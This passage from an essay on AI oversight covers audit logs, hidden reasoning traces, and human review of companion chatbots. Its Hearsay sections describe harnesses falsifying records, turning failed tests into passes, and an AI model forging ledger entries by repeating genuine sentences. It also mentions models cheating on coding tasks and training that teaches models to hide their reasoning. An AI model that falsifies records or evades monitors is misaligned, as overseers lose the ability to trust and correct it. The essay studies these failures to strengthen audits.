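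Better signatures or more frequent checkpoints can't solve the problem of missing entries, as Yue Zhao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*. The proof applies to claims that every action of a certain kind followed a policy, such as "a human reviewer read every message that scored above 90". The researchers make three assumptions:

- The company under audit writes its own records and may sign them. It may leave out an action, but it never records one that didn't happen.
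- An independent recorder, if there is one, accurately records everything that passes through it.
- The company can't alter or forge the independent recorder's entries.

An auditor applies a rule to the available records and judges a claim supported, contradicted or undecidable. A rule is sound if it never returns "supported" for a false claim or "contradicted" for a true one.

Now imagine two possible histories of the same evening. In the first, two messages scored above 90 and a reviewer read both. In the second, a third message also scored above 90, nobody read it, and the company left it out of the log. The claim is true in the first history and false in the second, but the logs are identical:

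log(history 1) = log(history 2)

A rule that reads only the log must give both histories the same verdict. "Supported" would be wrong for the second and "contradicted" would be wrong for the first, so a sound rule can only return "undecidable". Signatures, hash chains and checkpoints don't change this, because the software calculates them from the entries, which are the same in both histories.

The first assumption favours the company, because a real operator could invent entries as well as omit them. Without it, the log would be even weaker evidence for the claim. The proof works only if a violation could leave every independent record unchanged. If all flagged messages had to pass through a gateway that another organisation ran and logged, an auditor might be able to support the claim.

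The result is mostly a matter of logic, so it can't show how often companies leave things out of their logs. But it means that a maker can't justify calling its log complete by describing the cryptography in more detail.

A company's own log can still be good evidence against it. If the log contains a message with a score of 92, and a complete record kept by an independent review service contains no review of it, that single case contradicts the claim. Supporting the claim requires evidence about every message.

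Yue Zhao and colleagues imagine a firm whose AI agent sends emails. The agent's signed, hash-chained log passes verification and lists three external emails with attachments. The firm's mail gateway, which another team runs, lists four. The log may have lost an entry, the agent may have sent the email by a route that wasn't logged, or a person may have used the same account. The gateway's record doesn't show which of these happened, but without it nobody would know about the fourth email.

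Some technical documents use "completeness" more narrowly. *VAP-LAP* (2026), a proposal for recording what AI systems do in law and other fields, defines a "Completeness Invariant" that requires every attempt to have exactly one outcome. An auditor could use this rule to find a logged request whose answer is missing, but the log would still satisfy the rule if the software had recorded neither.

### The Hearsay study

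In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how these problems appear in working software. They studied harnesses, the programs that pass messages between a model and its tools and record what happened. All the harnesses were for coding agents, which write and repair software, so the study is only indirect evidence about consumer chatbots.

#### Sixteen frameworks and 28 false records

Dai and colleagues examined 16 frameworks with public source code, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, for a record that an outsider could check without trusting the harness. None had one. Thirteen kept nothing of the kind, and the other three kept only a log that the harness itself wrote. A language model rated the frameworks from their code. A model from another company agreed on 15 of the 16 ratings and also found no framework that qualified. Human raters checked some of the study's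 other ratings but not these.

The researchers then added a hash chain to one harness, aider, and made aider falsify its record while it ran. In 14 runs aider left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. All 28 falsified records passed verification. Anyone familiar with hash chains would expect this, but a buyer who sees "verified" beside a record could easily think the record is true.

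Records can also lose material by accident. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent three in one reply, the harness rejected the reply and prompted the model for a single call, but recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. Among 365 unaltered records, Dai and colleagues found 33 that would mislead a reader, nearly all of them from SWE-agent.

#### What readers noticed

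Dai and colleagues tested whether a careful reader would notice a false record that the cryptography can't detect. They took 115 records and made a copy of each with one item removed, changed or added. Three AI models and a panel of people judged the originals and the copies separately.

| Reader | Altered copies called altered | Originals called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
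| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85% | 42% |
| Majority of three people | 37% | 10% |

Gemini detected the most alterations, but it also flagged two in five originals as altered. Claude was the most useful overall but still missed half of the alterations. The researchers had refined their alterations until a strong model comparing both versions side by side could identify the altered one no more often than chance, so cruder tampering would probably be easier to detect.

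Missing material was especially hard to notice. When asked directly whether aider's records were faithful, Claude rejected all 14 records with an invented sentence but only 7 of the 14 with a missing reply. It also rejected 5 of 13 faithful records.

The models were much better at working out what the agent had been trying to fix, and named the fault in 74% to 91% of runs. But they overestimated the share of their evidence that came from sources other than the agent's own words by 18 to 55 percentage points. A company that has an AI model review its logs could therefore get a correct account of most conversations along with too much confidence in the records behind it.

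#### A second record

An independent record worked far better. Such a record covers the same events but is kept by a party that neither the logged system nor its operator controls. Dai and colleagues built a ledger that was independent of the harness. One part logged every message between the harness and the model, and another logged the programs that ran and the files that changed. They then compared the ledger with the harness's own record. An item found only in the ledger suggested an omission from the harness's record, and an item found only in the harness's record suggested that something had been invented or changed.

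For the strictest test, they fixed the rules for the comparison before creating any of the records. It exposed 64 of 66 alterations:

| Alteration | Exposed |
|---|---|
| Item added | 19 of 19 |
| Item changed | 16 of 17 |
| Item removed | 29 of 30 |

The check for added or changed items raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. The check for removed items reported gaps in 15 of them, but SWE-agent had in fact dropped real tool calls from those records. By the formula used earlier for small tests, the true false-alarm rate for added or changed items could still be as high as 4.3%. A later test with two more harnesses added 56 clean records and no false alarms, which lowers that limit to 2.6%. The later test also exposed 52 of 56 alterations.

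In an earlier test, the check flagged 37 of 115 clean records under the exceptions that Dai and colleagues had listed in advance. Most of these false alarms came from the last tool output of a run, which the harness never sends back to the model. Adding more exceptions reduced the false alarms to one.

The researchers also gave an AI model the rules and the ledger and asked it to invent entries that would pass. All 65 attempts with new text failed, but all 35 that repeated a genuine sentence from the record succeeded. A stricter rule, which accepts each genuine sentence only once, caught all 50 attempts in the second round, but it also flagged 2 of 21 clean records from one harness.

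In the hardest test, the harness changed failed test results into passes before the model saw them. The ledger's copy of the messages contained the same false results, so the messages alone could not have exposed the change. The other part of the ledger had recorded that the test program ended in failure, and this exposed the change in all 11 runs where it occurred.

### Who could keep the second record

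Dai and colleagues assumed that the operator was honest but the harness might not be. With a consumer chatbot, the operator's conduct is usually what's in question, so a second record on the operator's own computers would prove little.

The company that supplies the model could be an outside witness. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's stored copies of all 708 calls from their strictest test, and every copy matched the ledger exactly. An auditor could run the same check on a companion app that rents its model, if the provider had kept the calls and agreed to release them. ChatGPT has no separate provider, because OpenAI runs the models itself.

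The user's phone could keep a second record of the messages and replies it displayed, but that record would not include the reasoning trace, the governor's scores or the decisions of human reviewers. A linked parent account provides a second record of the alerts that arrived, which is how Common Sense Media's testers could tell that some were missing.

Checking the claim that a governor reviews every reply would take more than cryptographic protection. Someone outside the company would have to record the replies as they left the model, separately record the reviews as they took place, and look for replies without a review. These records would be another copy of private conversations, so Yue Zhao and colleagues recommend keeping only the fields that the auditor needs. Here, a time and a fingerprint for each reply would probably be enough, and the auditor wouldn't have to read any of the text.

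### Disputes over later edits

Cryptographic protection is most useful for finding out whether somebody changed or added an entry after the event. The lawsuit over Adam Raine's death involves a similar dispute. It isn't clear whether the self-harm scores in his family's complaint were produced during his conversations or by a later run of the classifier. If OpenAI had sent a daily checkpoint of its moderation log to an outside timestamping service, the court could find out which scores were in the log before he died.

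The same evidence can protect a company. Suppose the mother in the earlier example produces a screenshot of a cruel reply, but the company's log shows a kind one. If the log matches a checkpoint from the night of the conversation, the company can show that it didn't soften the entry after she complained. The screenshot could still be genuine if the software logged a different reply from the one it displayed.

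A protected log can also expose an employee who edits a database to hide a mistake, or an intruder who tries to cover his tracks. The company itself may want to know this more than anyone else does. Protecting the log takes little time, since the full system that Bindschaedler and colleagues tested took about 48 microseconds for a typical event.

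## Who can read the log, and when that is transparency

Protecting a log takes little effort, but it helps only the people who can read its contents. A log makes a system transparent to a particular reader if that person can learn a particular fact from it well enough to do a particular thing. A company that calls its product "transparent" therefore has to specify who can learn what, about which system, and what they can do with that knowledge.

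### Four readers of one entry

Suppose a 16-year-old tells a companion app that she has stopped eating. The governor gives her message a self-harm score of 92, and a reviewer dismisses the flag after ten seconds. The log records the message, the reply, the reasoning trace, the score and the reviewer's decision. What the log makes transparent depends on who is allowed to read it.

| The log is | What the reader can learn | What the reader can do |
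|---|---|---|
| Sealed, for the maker only | Who dismissed the flag, and how often this happens | Retrain the reviewers, or do nothing |
| Readable by the user | That her message scored 92 and nobody responded | Complain, sue or leave |
| Open to an appointed auditor | How many similar flags the reviewers dismissed this year | Report it, if the terms of the appointment allow this |
| Public | All of this, for every user | Campaign, investigate, or harass the girl |

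A sealed log can be useful to a conscientious maker, but the girl's parents learn only what the company decides to tell them.

If she can read her own entries, she has good evidence for a complaint. She still can't tell how often the reviewers dismiss such flags, because she would need to see other people's entries. She could also use the scores to work out how to word a message so that nobody notices it.

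The auditor can compare thousands of cases but can't help this girl, because her flag may be months old by the time the auditor sees it. The public log has the most readers and is the worst of the four. Removing her name would not reliably hide her, since months of conversation are likely to mention her school, her friends and her illness. Few members of the public could make sense of a million entries.

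It also matters which system the log covers, because an app maker that rents its model doesn't hold the model's original reasoning.

### What Anthropic's and OpenAI's customers receive

Anthropic returns Claude's reasoning in "thinking blocks". According to *Thinking*, Anthropic's developer documentation as of November 2026, each block has a text field and a signature field. The text field either holds a summary written by a different model or is empty. Most recent Claude models leave it empty by default, so an app maker that logs "thoughts" without changing this setting stores blank entries.

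The signature field holds the full reasoning in encrypted form. The customer sends it back unchanged with later messages, and Anthropic's server decrypts it so that Claude can continue from its earlier reasoning. Some blocks arrive with encrypted content and no text field because a safety redaction has withheld part of the reasoning. Anthropic warns that software which keeps only the ordinary thinking blocks will silently drop these. A log made by such software would not show that anything was missing.

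While using tools, some Claude models also write progress updates for the person watching. If the customer has asked for summaries, these updates come back in the same form as summarised reasoning, and the customer can't tell them apart. A log of "thoughts" could therefore include text the model wrote for an audience.

*Differences in thinking across model versions*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, explains that Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full thinking, while Claude 4 models return summaries. An app maker that made this upgrade got a better model, but its log of the model's thinking became less informative.

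OpenAI's arrangement is similar. Its *Reasoning models* (June 2026 version) states that the company doesn't expose raw reasoning but will supply a summary on request. The customer can also see how many tokens the reasoning used. In one sample response, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens are reasoning, and the customer pays for all of them but can read about a seventh.

A summary can still show readers an option that the model dropped. In another sample, someone asks for the capital of France. According to the summary, the model considered adding a hint of the city's charm, but its answer is only "The capital of France is Paris."

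An app maker that wants raw traces can run an open model on its own computers. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how to process the full reasoning of the company's open models, and notes that the company's hosted models don't provide their full reasoning. The app maker would then be responsible for whatever the traces contain.

### Encrypted entries that nobody in a dispute can read

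In *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, McCanna describes looking for Claude's reasoning in the session logs on his own computer. He found a 600-character signature but no text, and only Anthropic could read the reasoning.

Suppose the maker of a companion app stores such blocks in a hash chain and sends regular checkpoints to an outside auditor. The auditor can prove that nobody has changed a block since a given checkpoint, but can't read the block's reasoning. The auditor would learn more from an unprotected file of plain summaries. The maker could truthfully advertise "cryptographically protected thoughts" even if neither the maker, the user nor the auditor could read them.

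The word "signature" may also mislead, because outsiders aren't meant to check this one. Anthropic tells customers to treat its signature field as opaque, and its own server checks the signature when a block comes back.

In principle, an investigator could use this check to look for edits in a stored conversation by resubmitting it. On several recent models, each block is tied to the conversation before it, and the server may return an error if an earlier message has changed. But blocks from some models work only in the account that produced them or one linked to it, and in any other account the server ignores them without returning an error. So the investigator would need help from the company under investigation, and the test still wouldn't reveal the reasoning.

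Encryption can also leave one company with a text and another with its key. Some of OpenAI's business customers have an agreement that OpenAI won't retain their data. OpenAI can return encrypted reasoning to these customers, who store it and send it back with the next request. OpenAI keeps the key but no copy of the reasoning. This is good for privacy, but an investigator who wanted to read the reasoning would need both companies to cooperate.

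Users may be told that an AI's reasoning is encrypted for safety without being told who can still decrypt it. AWS's *Thinking encryption*, for example, suggests telling them that some of Claude's reasoning "has been automatically encrypted for safety reasons" and that this doesn't affect the quality of responses.

### Why the companies hide raw reasoning

In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, the software developer Willison quotes OpenAI's explanation for hiding the traces from users when it released its first reasoning models in September 2024. OpenAI cited user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the traces, and said it did not want to show users "an unaligned chain of thought". Willison objected to the decision as a developer who builds on these models. Anthropic says its summaries prevent misuse, but gives no detail on that page.

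The competitive reason is that a rival could collect many raw traces and train its own model to reason the same way. Davies and Bearman accept this concern as legitimate, and add that models sometimes write dangerous information in a trace but leave it out of the answer. For example, a model asked about household chemicals might work through a hazardous mixture before declining to describe it, and a user who could read the trace would still get the recipe.

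The monitoring reason is that if users could read the traces, the company would be under pressure to make them presentable. asimovaddendum's *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* explains OpenAI's fear that this would lead to moderating traces during training. As described earlier, such moderation can teach a model to leave its bad thoughts unwritten. Hiding traces from users may therefore keep them more useful to whoever is allowed to read them.

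These are good reasons not to give every customer a stream of raw traces, but they are much weaker reasons not to let a court-appointed expert read forty traces from one teenager's account. Forty traces are of little use to a rival, and the expert can keep a dangerous passage confidential. The monitoring reason also depends on someone reading the traces, and at present the readers are mostly the developers. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells customers that the company's systems monitor GPT-6 Astra for misalignment and trigger alerts when necessary.

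### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple offers a different kind of transparency with Private Cloud Compute, the servers it introduced in 2024 for AI requests that are too demanding for a phone. Apple keeps a public log containing a fingerprint of every software version these servers run, and it can add entries but can't secretly remove them. A user's device sends a request only to a server that can prove, through hardware attestation, that it runs a listed version. Apple also publishes the software so that security researchers can inspect it.

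The public log contains software versions but no conversations. Researchers can therefore check which program handles people's requests, but they can't find out what the model wrote to anyone, because Apple designed the servers to delete each request after answering it and to prevent even its own staff from reading it.

A companion app built this way could let outsiders confirm that every reply passes through the governor its maker described. But if its chatbot encouraged a boy to skip meals, the operator would have no record for his mother to request. The family would have only what his phone had saved, which wouldn't include the chatbot's reasoning.

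### What a readable log exposes

A log detailed enough to investigate a companion app also records what people tell a chatbot when they think nobody is listening. eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* describes a survey of 1,950 Australian children aged 10 to 17, in which 79% had used an AI assistant or companion. Of those, 22% had chatted with one about their feelings or problems, and 20% had asked for advice about their mental health. Adults ask chatbots about affairs, debts, addictions and whether to leave a marriage.

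A court can make a company keep chats that users have deleted. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had deleted themselves. The order did not affect business customers with a zero-retention agreement. The New York Times and other publishers had sued OpenAI over copyright, and most of the users whose chats it had to keep were not involved in the case. The duty to keep new chats ended that September. Wang later ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs a sample of 20 million chats with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld that order in January 2026.

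Users also can't count on the protection they would have with a lawyer. In February 2026, Judge Jed Rakoff ruled in *United States v. Heppner* that attorney-client privilege did not cover a fraud defendant's exchanges with Claude. He reasoned that Claude isn't a lawyer and that Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to disclose users' data. The law isn't settled, however, and in the same month a magistrate judge in Michigan held that a separate rule protected a self-represented plaintiff's use of ChatGPT as preparation for her case.

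Logging the "thoughts" makes the exposure worse. Suppose a woman asks a companion app how to tell her children about a divorce, and the trace includes the line "User may be unstable, avoid upsetting her." She never sees the line, so she can't correct it. If her husband's lawyer obtains the log in a custody case, she has to respond in court to a language model's passing guess about her. The maker logged that line for safety, but it could harm her more than anything the chatbot told her.

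In practice, this rules out public logs of conversations and makes a complete, permanent record of everyone's chats very hard to justify. It is a weaker objection to letting a few people read a few entries for a stated purpose.

### Sampling, deletion and limited access

An auditor often doesn't need to read everything. Suppose the maker of the governor in the earlier example, which raises about 5,000 flags per million exchanges, claims that a person reviews each flag. The auditor picks 300 flags at random and, without opening any conversations, finds a reviewer's decision for all of them. By the formula used earlier for tests without errors, the share of unreviewed flags is then at most about 1.2%, or roughly 60 of the 5,000.

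An outside checkpoint made before the auditor chose the 300 entries would show that the company didn't add missing decisions afterwards, though the company could have invented them earlier. Sampling is also bad at catching rare events, such as the ten harmful exchanges the same governor missed among nearly a million.

Deleting log entries after a fixed period limits what a thief or litigant can obtain, but deletion after 30 days would have destroyed the evidence in both disputes described earlier. OpenAI flagged the Tumbler Ridge account eight months before the shooting, and the flags alleged in the Raine case began about eight months before the family sued.

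A company could delete most conversations after 30 days, keep flagged ones for a year, and keep only the time, score, decision and fingerprint after that. At a flag rate of 0.5%, it would keep the full text of one exchange in 200 for the year. But it would delete the exchanges the governor missed, which are the ones an investigator most needs to measure recall. The company would therefore also have to keep a small random sample of unflagged exchanges, and the people in that sample would lose some privacy even though their chats had raised no concern. A court can also suspend any schedule like this, as Wang did.

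Limiting who may read the log avoids some of these problems. Davies and Bearman recommend that developers give raw traces only to qualified third parties, such as governments, accredited researchers, independent verification organisations and evaluators who work inside the company. They propose this mainly to protect trade secrets and keep dangerous information from spreading, but it would also protect users. The recommendation leaves open who decides that a reader is qualified. If the developer chooses its own readers and can end their access, those who report unwelcome findings may not be invited back.

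### What outside evaluators can see

Some of this access already exists. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, ran a pilot assessment of risks from leading models in early 2026. According to Davies and Bearman, the participating developers gave METR access to internal models and their raw traces under agreed terms. METR has also tested OpenAI's internal monitoring of AI agents and found weaknesses in its coverage that readers could hardly have discovered from ordinary product documentation.

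Google DeepMind says it may share raw traces when this is proportionate to a specific purpose. Anthropic says it would generally try to share details of a model's architecture with evaluators if those details are highly relevant to a risk assessment, but warns of leaks. Both statements leave the developer to judge what is proportionate or relevant.

METR's pilot shows that a company can share raw traces without publishing them. The pilot doesn't make a companion app transparent to a parent, because METR was assessing the risks of the most advanced models and had no reason to examine one family's chats.

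Everyone else depends on what developers publish. The audit by Davies and Bearman found that no leading developer fully reported all five indicators. A "partial" mark typically meant that a company had tested only one domain or used only one method, had published the result in a research paper rather than the model's official report, or had released summaries instead of raw data. The companies ran most of the evaluations privately, so outsiders would struggle to repeat them. The audit relied on public documents, and Davies and Bearman recommend repeating it with deeper access.

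The researchers chose the five indicators from 21 candidates, scoring each out of 25 for qualities such as how informative it is and whether outsiders could verify it. Third-party access to traces scored highest, at 22, because outsiders can use the traces to check a developer's other figures. Training pressure on the trace scored only 12 and was not selected. The researchers call it the best-documented cause of obscured reasoning, but companies treat it as sensitive and outsiders can't verify it. A developer could therefore publish all five indicators without revealing whether it had trained its model to write cleaner thoughts. The scores are rough, since one researcher assigned them and another reviewed them.

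Publishing a bad result doesn't oblige a company to act on it, either. OpenAI reported the decline in Astra's monitorability and released the model anyway. But without the report, outsiders would have had much less to question.

### Australia's notices to companion apps

Regulators can also demand answers. On 16 October 2025, Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, sent legal notices to the makers of four companion apps: Character.AI, Chai, Nomi and Chub AI. The companies had to explain how they had protected children between July and September 2025. The questions covered the checks on users' messages and the models' replies, the error rates of those checks, and the number of safety staff.

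| App | Checks on replies | Error rate of its tools | Trust and safety staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | Classifiers on all relevant models | None given, but it said it measured precision and recall | 37 |
| Chai | On the models it hosted, but not on one that a partner ran | "High, medium or low", depending on the tool | 6.5 |
| Nomi | On some models only | No longer recorded, or unknown | None dedicated, out of 7 employees |
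| Chub AI | None | None | None |

Chub AI told eSafety that it relied on choosing models it thought less likely to produce adult content. Nomi did not check its main proprietary model's replies for pornography. eSafety also found that Chai and Nomi did not direct users to help when they detected self-harm in a message, and that Chub AI did not check messages for self-harm at all.

The replies have to be read carefully. eSafety's percentages are shares of models, not of conversations, so a company that checked nine out of ten models could still have left most of its conversations unchecked if they took place on the tenth. Some figures also conflict. The report's text gives the share of Nomi's models with no self-harm check on replies as 17%, but the chart description gives 83%. eSafety also concluded that Chai did not refer users to help, but Chai said that it switched flagged conversations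 to a model that offered "resources and de-escalation for self-harm".

eSafety did not test any of the answers, and it withheld some information from the published report. It also makes no judgement about how well the companies' tools worked. A parent can learn from the report that Character.AI had classifiers on its replies, but not how many harmful replies they caught.

Even so, eSafety learned more about these governors from the notices than it could have from a log of one child's chats. It learned where checks were missing, which companies had no staff to respond to a flag, and which couldn't state their error rates. It did this without publishing anyone's conversations, so the privacy objection to open logs hardly applies to this kind of disclosure.

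Several companies changed their products after the notices. Chub AI withdrew from Australia, and Character.AI ended open-ended chat there for users under 18. Chai stopped offering free access in the country and began redirecting some harmful prompts. Nomi said it had improved its detection of self-harm and child sexual abuse material. The notices may not have caused all of these changes, since new Australian rules on age-restricted material were also due to take effect in March 2026.

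## When monitoring and logging amount to meaningful oversight

Someone can have full access to a log and still not oversee the product. Suppose a reviewer at a companion app reads every flagged conversation but can only mark each flag as "seen". She knows what the chatbot is doing but can't change it. Philosophers, psychologists and lawyers have tried to work out what else she would need for meaningful oversight. They were mostly thinking about weapons, courts and hiring, but their conditions can also be applied to a chatbot with a governor.

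### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where campaigners and governments used it without agreeing on what it meant. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) observes that a person "in the loop" may control very little. She might press a button whenever a light goes on, without the information needed to do anything else. The paper proposes two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

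Under the tracking condition, the system must respond to the moral reasons of the people responsible for it and to the facts that bear on those reasons, so that its behaviour would change if those facts did. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate a failure with an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but was detecting snow in the background. It answered correctly until someone showed it a husky in the snow. A governor that reacts to the word "suicide" instead of to danger has the same fault, because it would flag a history essay that uses the word and pass a coded message that signals danger.

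The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be in a position to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. Suppose an app's engineers know that its classifier misses coded language, but assume the safety team answers for missed cases. The safety team accepts that duty, but believes the classifier misses almost nothing. Neither team meets both parts of the condition, which leaves a responsibility gap. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, defines such a gap as a situation in which no moral agent is responsible.

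A log can help an investigator find out who did what. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven insist that tracing requires people who are able and motivated to prevent harm, not just someone to blame afterwards. Keeping a log doesn't ensure that there are such people.

### What an effective overseer needs

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) looks at the overseer instead of the system. It treats reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight and argues that a person can reduce risk effectively only if she meets four conditions.

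| Condition | What it means | How a reviewer at a companion app could lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | She can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects | She can close a flag but can't pause the chatbot |
| Epistemic access | She knows enough about the situation and her options | She sees one message without the conversation around it |
| Self-control | She can choose any available action and carry it out | She is exhausted at the end of a night shift |
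| Fitting intentions | She wants to reduce the risk, with due regard for other interests | Her bonus depends on how long users stay online |

Sterz and colleagues state plainly that a mere observer is not enough. They also exclude "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work. In their account, the first three conditions together make a person morally responsible, which gives them a short formula:

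effectiveness = moral responsibility + fitting intentions

Each condition is a matter of degree, and the level a person needs depends on the setting. This is reasonable, since a homework helper doesn't need the same supervision as a companion for people in crisis. But Sterz and colleagues don't say how much is enough, which a regulator would most need to know.

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) also connects these conditions with research on job design, and suggests that motivating, satisfying work could make overseers more likely to have fitting intentions. Reviewing a queue in which nearly every flag is a false alarm is unlikely to have that effect.

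### Green's case against human-oversight policies

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, doubts that people can oversee algorithms effectively. He surveyed 41 policy documents on governments' use of algorithms. Some restrict fully automated decisions, others let officials override the algorithm, and the most demanding require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green argues that none of these approaches reliably protects the public.

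An agency can escape a ban on "solely" automated decisions by having someone approve each one without thinking. Officials who do use their discretion often use it badly. Police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct about three times as often as they were. Judges in several parts of the United States made the opposite mistake, frequently overriding an algorithm's recommendation to release a defendant, which increased the number of people detained.

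Some of the evidence shows that human review can work in a particular setting. Green cites a study of child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who overrode many of an algorithm's errors, and Sterz and colleagues point to other operators who caught a machine's mistakes. But a company shouldn't assume that human review works in its own setting.

Green proposes institutional oversight instead. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify its choice in writing and show evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency couldn't go ahead without approval. Private app makers have no equivalent democratic process, but a regulator could require the same evidence before they advertise their reviewers as a safeguard.

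In all three accounts, having a human present is not enough for oversight, but the accounts differ on where to look for it. For Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, a system can be under control even if nobody watches each decision, provided it responds to the right reasons and someone further removed from those decisions understands the system and is responsible for it. Sterz and colleagues look for a capable person, while Green looks at the institution that chose the system.

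The two accounts also treat bad purposes differently. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a commander who knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control of it. By the same reasoning, a company that deliberately designs a companion to keep lonely people online could be in full control of its product. Sterz and colleagues would not count an overseer with that aim as effective, and a parent who asks whether anyone oversees an app wants this stricter standard.

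### The full argument for the specimen claim

The specimen claim in the opening section mentions a governor, a log of the AI's thoughts and cryptographic protection. To conclude from these that someone meaningfully oversees the product, its defender has to argue from five premises:

1. The governor covers all of the AI's activity.
2. The log shows what moved the AI.
3. The log is complete and unaltered.
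4. Someone competent and independent reads it.
5. That person can intervene, and answers for not doing so.

If all five are true, the conclusion is hard to reject. The first four give the reader knowledge, and the fifth gives her power and responsibility. Her independence makes conflicting motives less likely. But the specimen claim supports at most the first three, and it doesn't mention a reader.

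### Coverage, reasoning and an intact log

Complete coverage is a realistic aim for a chat product, because a classifier can score every exchange at low cost. But "all activity" may mean only what passes through one channel. A governor on the text chat might never receive voice calls or replies from a model that a partner company runs. According to Yue Zhao and colleagues, checking that a log covers every external action requires comparing it, in both directions, with an independent record that every such action must reach. Even this can't rule out an action that bypassed every recorded path.

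The defender can correctly reply that oversight doesn't need total coverage because auditors work from samples, but a sample from the text chat provides no information about the voice calls. The premise is still useful in a weaker form, in which the operator knows what the governor doesn't cover and has someone check those parts another way.

The best evidence for the second premise is the experiment in which a monitor caught models cheating on programming tasks. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues add in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* that reading traces could work far better than reading actions and outputs alone, and that GPT-4o could monitor a stronger model, o3-mini. The second finding is encouraging because an overseer may often be less capable than the system it oversees.

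But traces can leave out what influenced an answer, and those of some leading models have become less informative. Still, an overseer often doesn't need to know the true cause. Someone who reads that a chatbot advised a boy to skip meals can intervene without knowing why it did. The cause matters more to the engineers who have to prevent the next case. The defender can therefore replace the premise with a weaker one, that the log shows enough to recognise harm and choose a response. A log of prompts, replies and governor scores might meet that standard without containing any "thoughts".

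The third premise needs outside checkpoints to expose later edits and an independent record to expose missing entries. Yue Zhao and colleagues add that the claim must be specific enough to test, so it has to specify the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. "Our logs are complete" specifies none of these. "Every reply sent to users in March is in our log, according to the delivery records of a separate company" is much closer to a testable claim.

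### A competent and independent reader

The argument for the fourth premise is that skilled readers find things automated checks miss, as the psychologists who studied the Ash chatbot did. But companies usually offer only a recorded click as evidence that someone read a conversation.

Yue Zhao and colleagues give an invented example in which a firm's policy requires a person to approve every external email with an attachment through a separate authorization server. For one email, the AI agent's log contains a confirmation under a user's name, but the server has no matching approval. If the server's records are complete, this email alone contradicts the firm's claim that it followed the policy. Even a valid approval wouldn't show what the approver understood. Similarly, a log entry marked "reviewed" doesn't show whether the reviewer considered the material carefully or glanced at it for ten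 seconds.

*AI Oversight, Liability Laundering, and the Risk Managers*, a 2026 opinion post on a forum hosted by the European Commission, calls such review ceremonial. Its example is a radiologist who signs off on a thousand AI readings in a shift, which would allow about 29 seconds for each if the shift lasted eight hours. The post also takes a law firm's filing of AI-invented citations as proof that no human review can work. That conclusion is much too strong, because one failure shows that review can fail but not how often it does.

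An operator could measure how well its reviewers recognise harm by adding known harmful conversations to the queue and counting how many they identify. It could then shorten the queue until they identify most of them. The results would be far better evidence of competence than the number of conversations marked "reviewed".

To be independent, an overseer needs a role without conflicting duties as well as good character. Sterz and colleagues describe a manager who must correct unfairness in a hiring system while also picking the best candidates. If she can correct the unfairness only by inviting people who look less suitable, her two duties conflict. A safety reviewer who reports to the head of user growth faces a similar conflict. An outsider avoids it but knows less about the product, so she needs the right to question its engineers as well as read its log.

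### Machines that review machines

The most practical objection to the fourth premise is that people can't read everything. Suppose a companion app handles a million exchanges a day, and each takes two minutes to read with its reasoning trace. Reading them all would take about 33,000 hours a day, which would require more than 5,500 people reading for six hours each. Even a conscientious operator has to let a machine choose which exchanges human reviewers read.

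A monitor can improve human review by selecting which conversations the overseer reads. Sterz and colleagues list the preselection of cases among the things that help an overseer, because she can examine a few dozen conversations properly but not several thousand. The results from Baker and colleagues suggest that the monitor can be less capable than the chatbot.

A reviewer who works only from a queue of flagged conversations never sees the ones the machine misses. Automation bias can then lead to an omission error, in which a person fails to act because no alert appeared. A careful pilot can avoid some omission errors by looking at other instruments, but this reviewer has nothing else to check, so her competence can't help with a conversation that never reaches her.

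The monitor may also share the chatbot's weaknesses. According to the opinion post, it is often the same model with different instructions, or another model from the same company with overlapping training data. Suppose a chatbot wrongly answers 100 harmful requests, and its monitor misses 10% of harmful replies. If their failures are unrelated, about 10 harmful replies reach users. But if 50 of the chatbot's 100 failures involve slang that neither model recognises, the monitor misses all 50 and about 5 of the others, so about 55 reach users.

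The post predicts that monitors will gradually adopt the strategies of the systems they watch, but this is speculation, and the post offers no measurements. The narrower concern, that monitors may miss the same harmful requests as those systems, has better support, since Karne found that guards tended to miss the softly worded requests that the chatbot answered. The overlap can vary, though, since Anthropic's probe and external classifier made partly different mistakes.

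A third machine added to check the second would itself need checking. People can oversee the reviewing machine without reading everything it reads, but they need to know how often it is wrong, from evidence that doesn't depend on its own verdicts. They can read a random sample of the conversations it passed, investigate complaints from users and families, and plant test cases. If an operator plants 200 harmful conversations in a month and the machine flags 170, its recall on such cases is probably between 79% and 90%.

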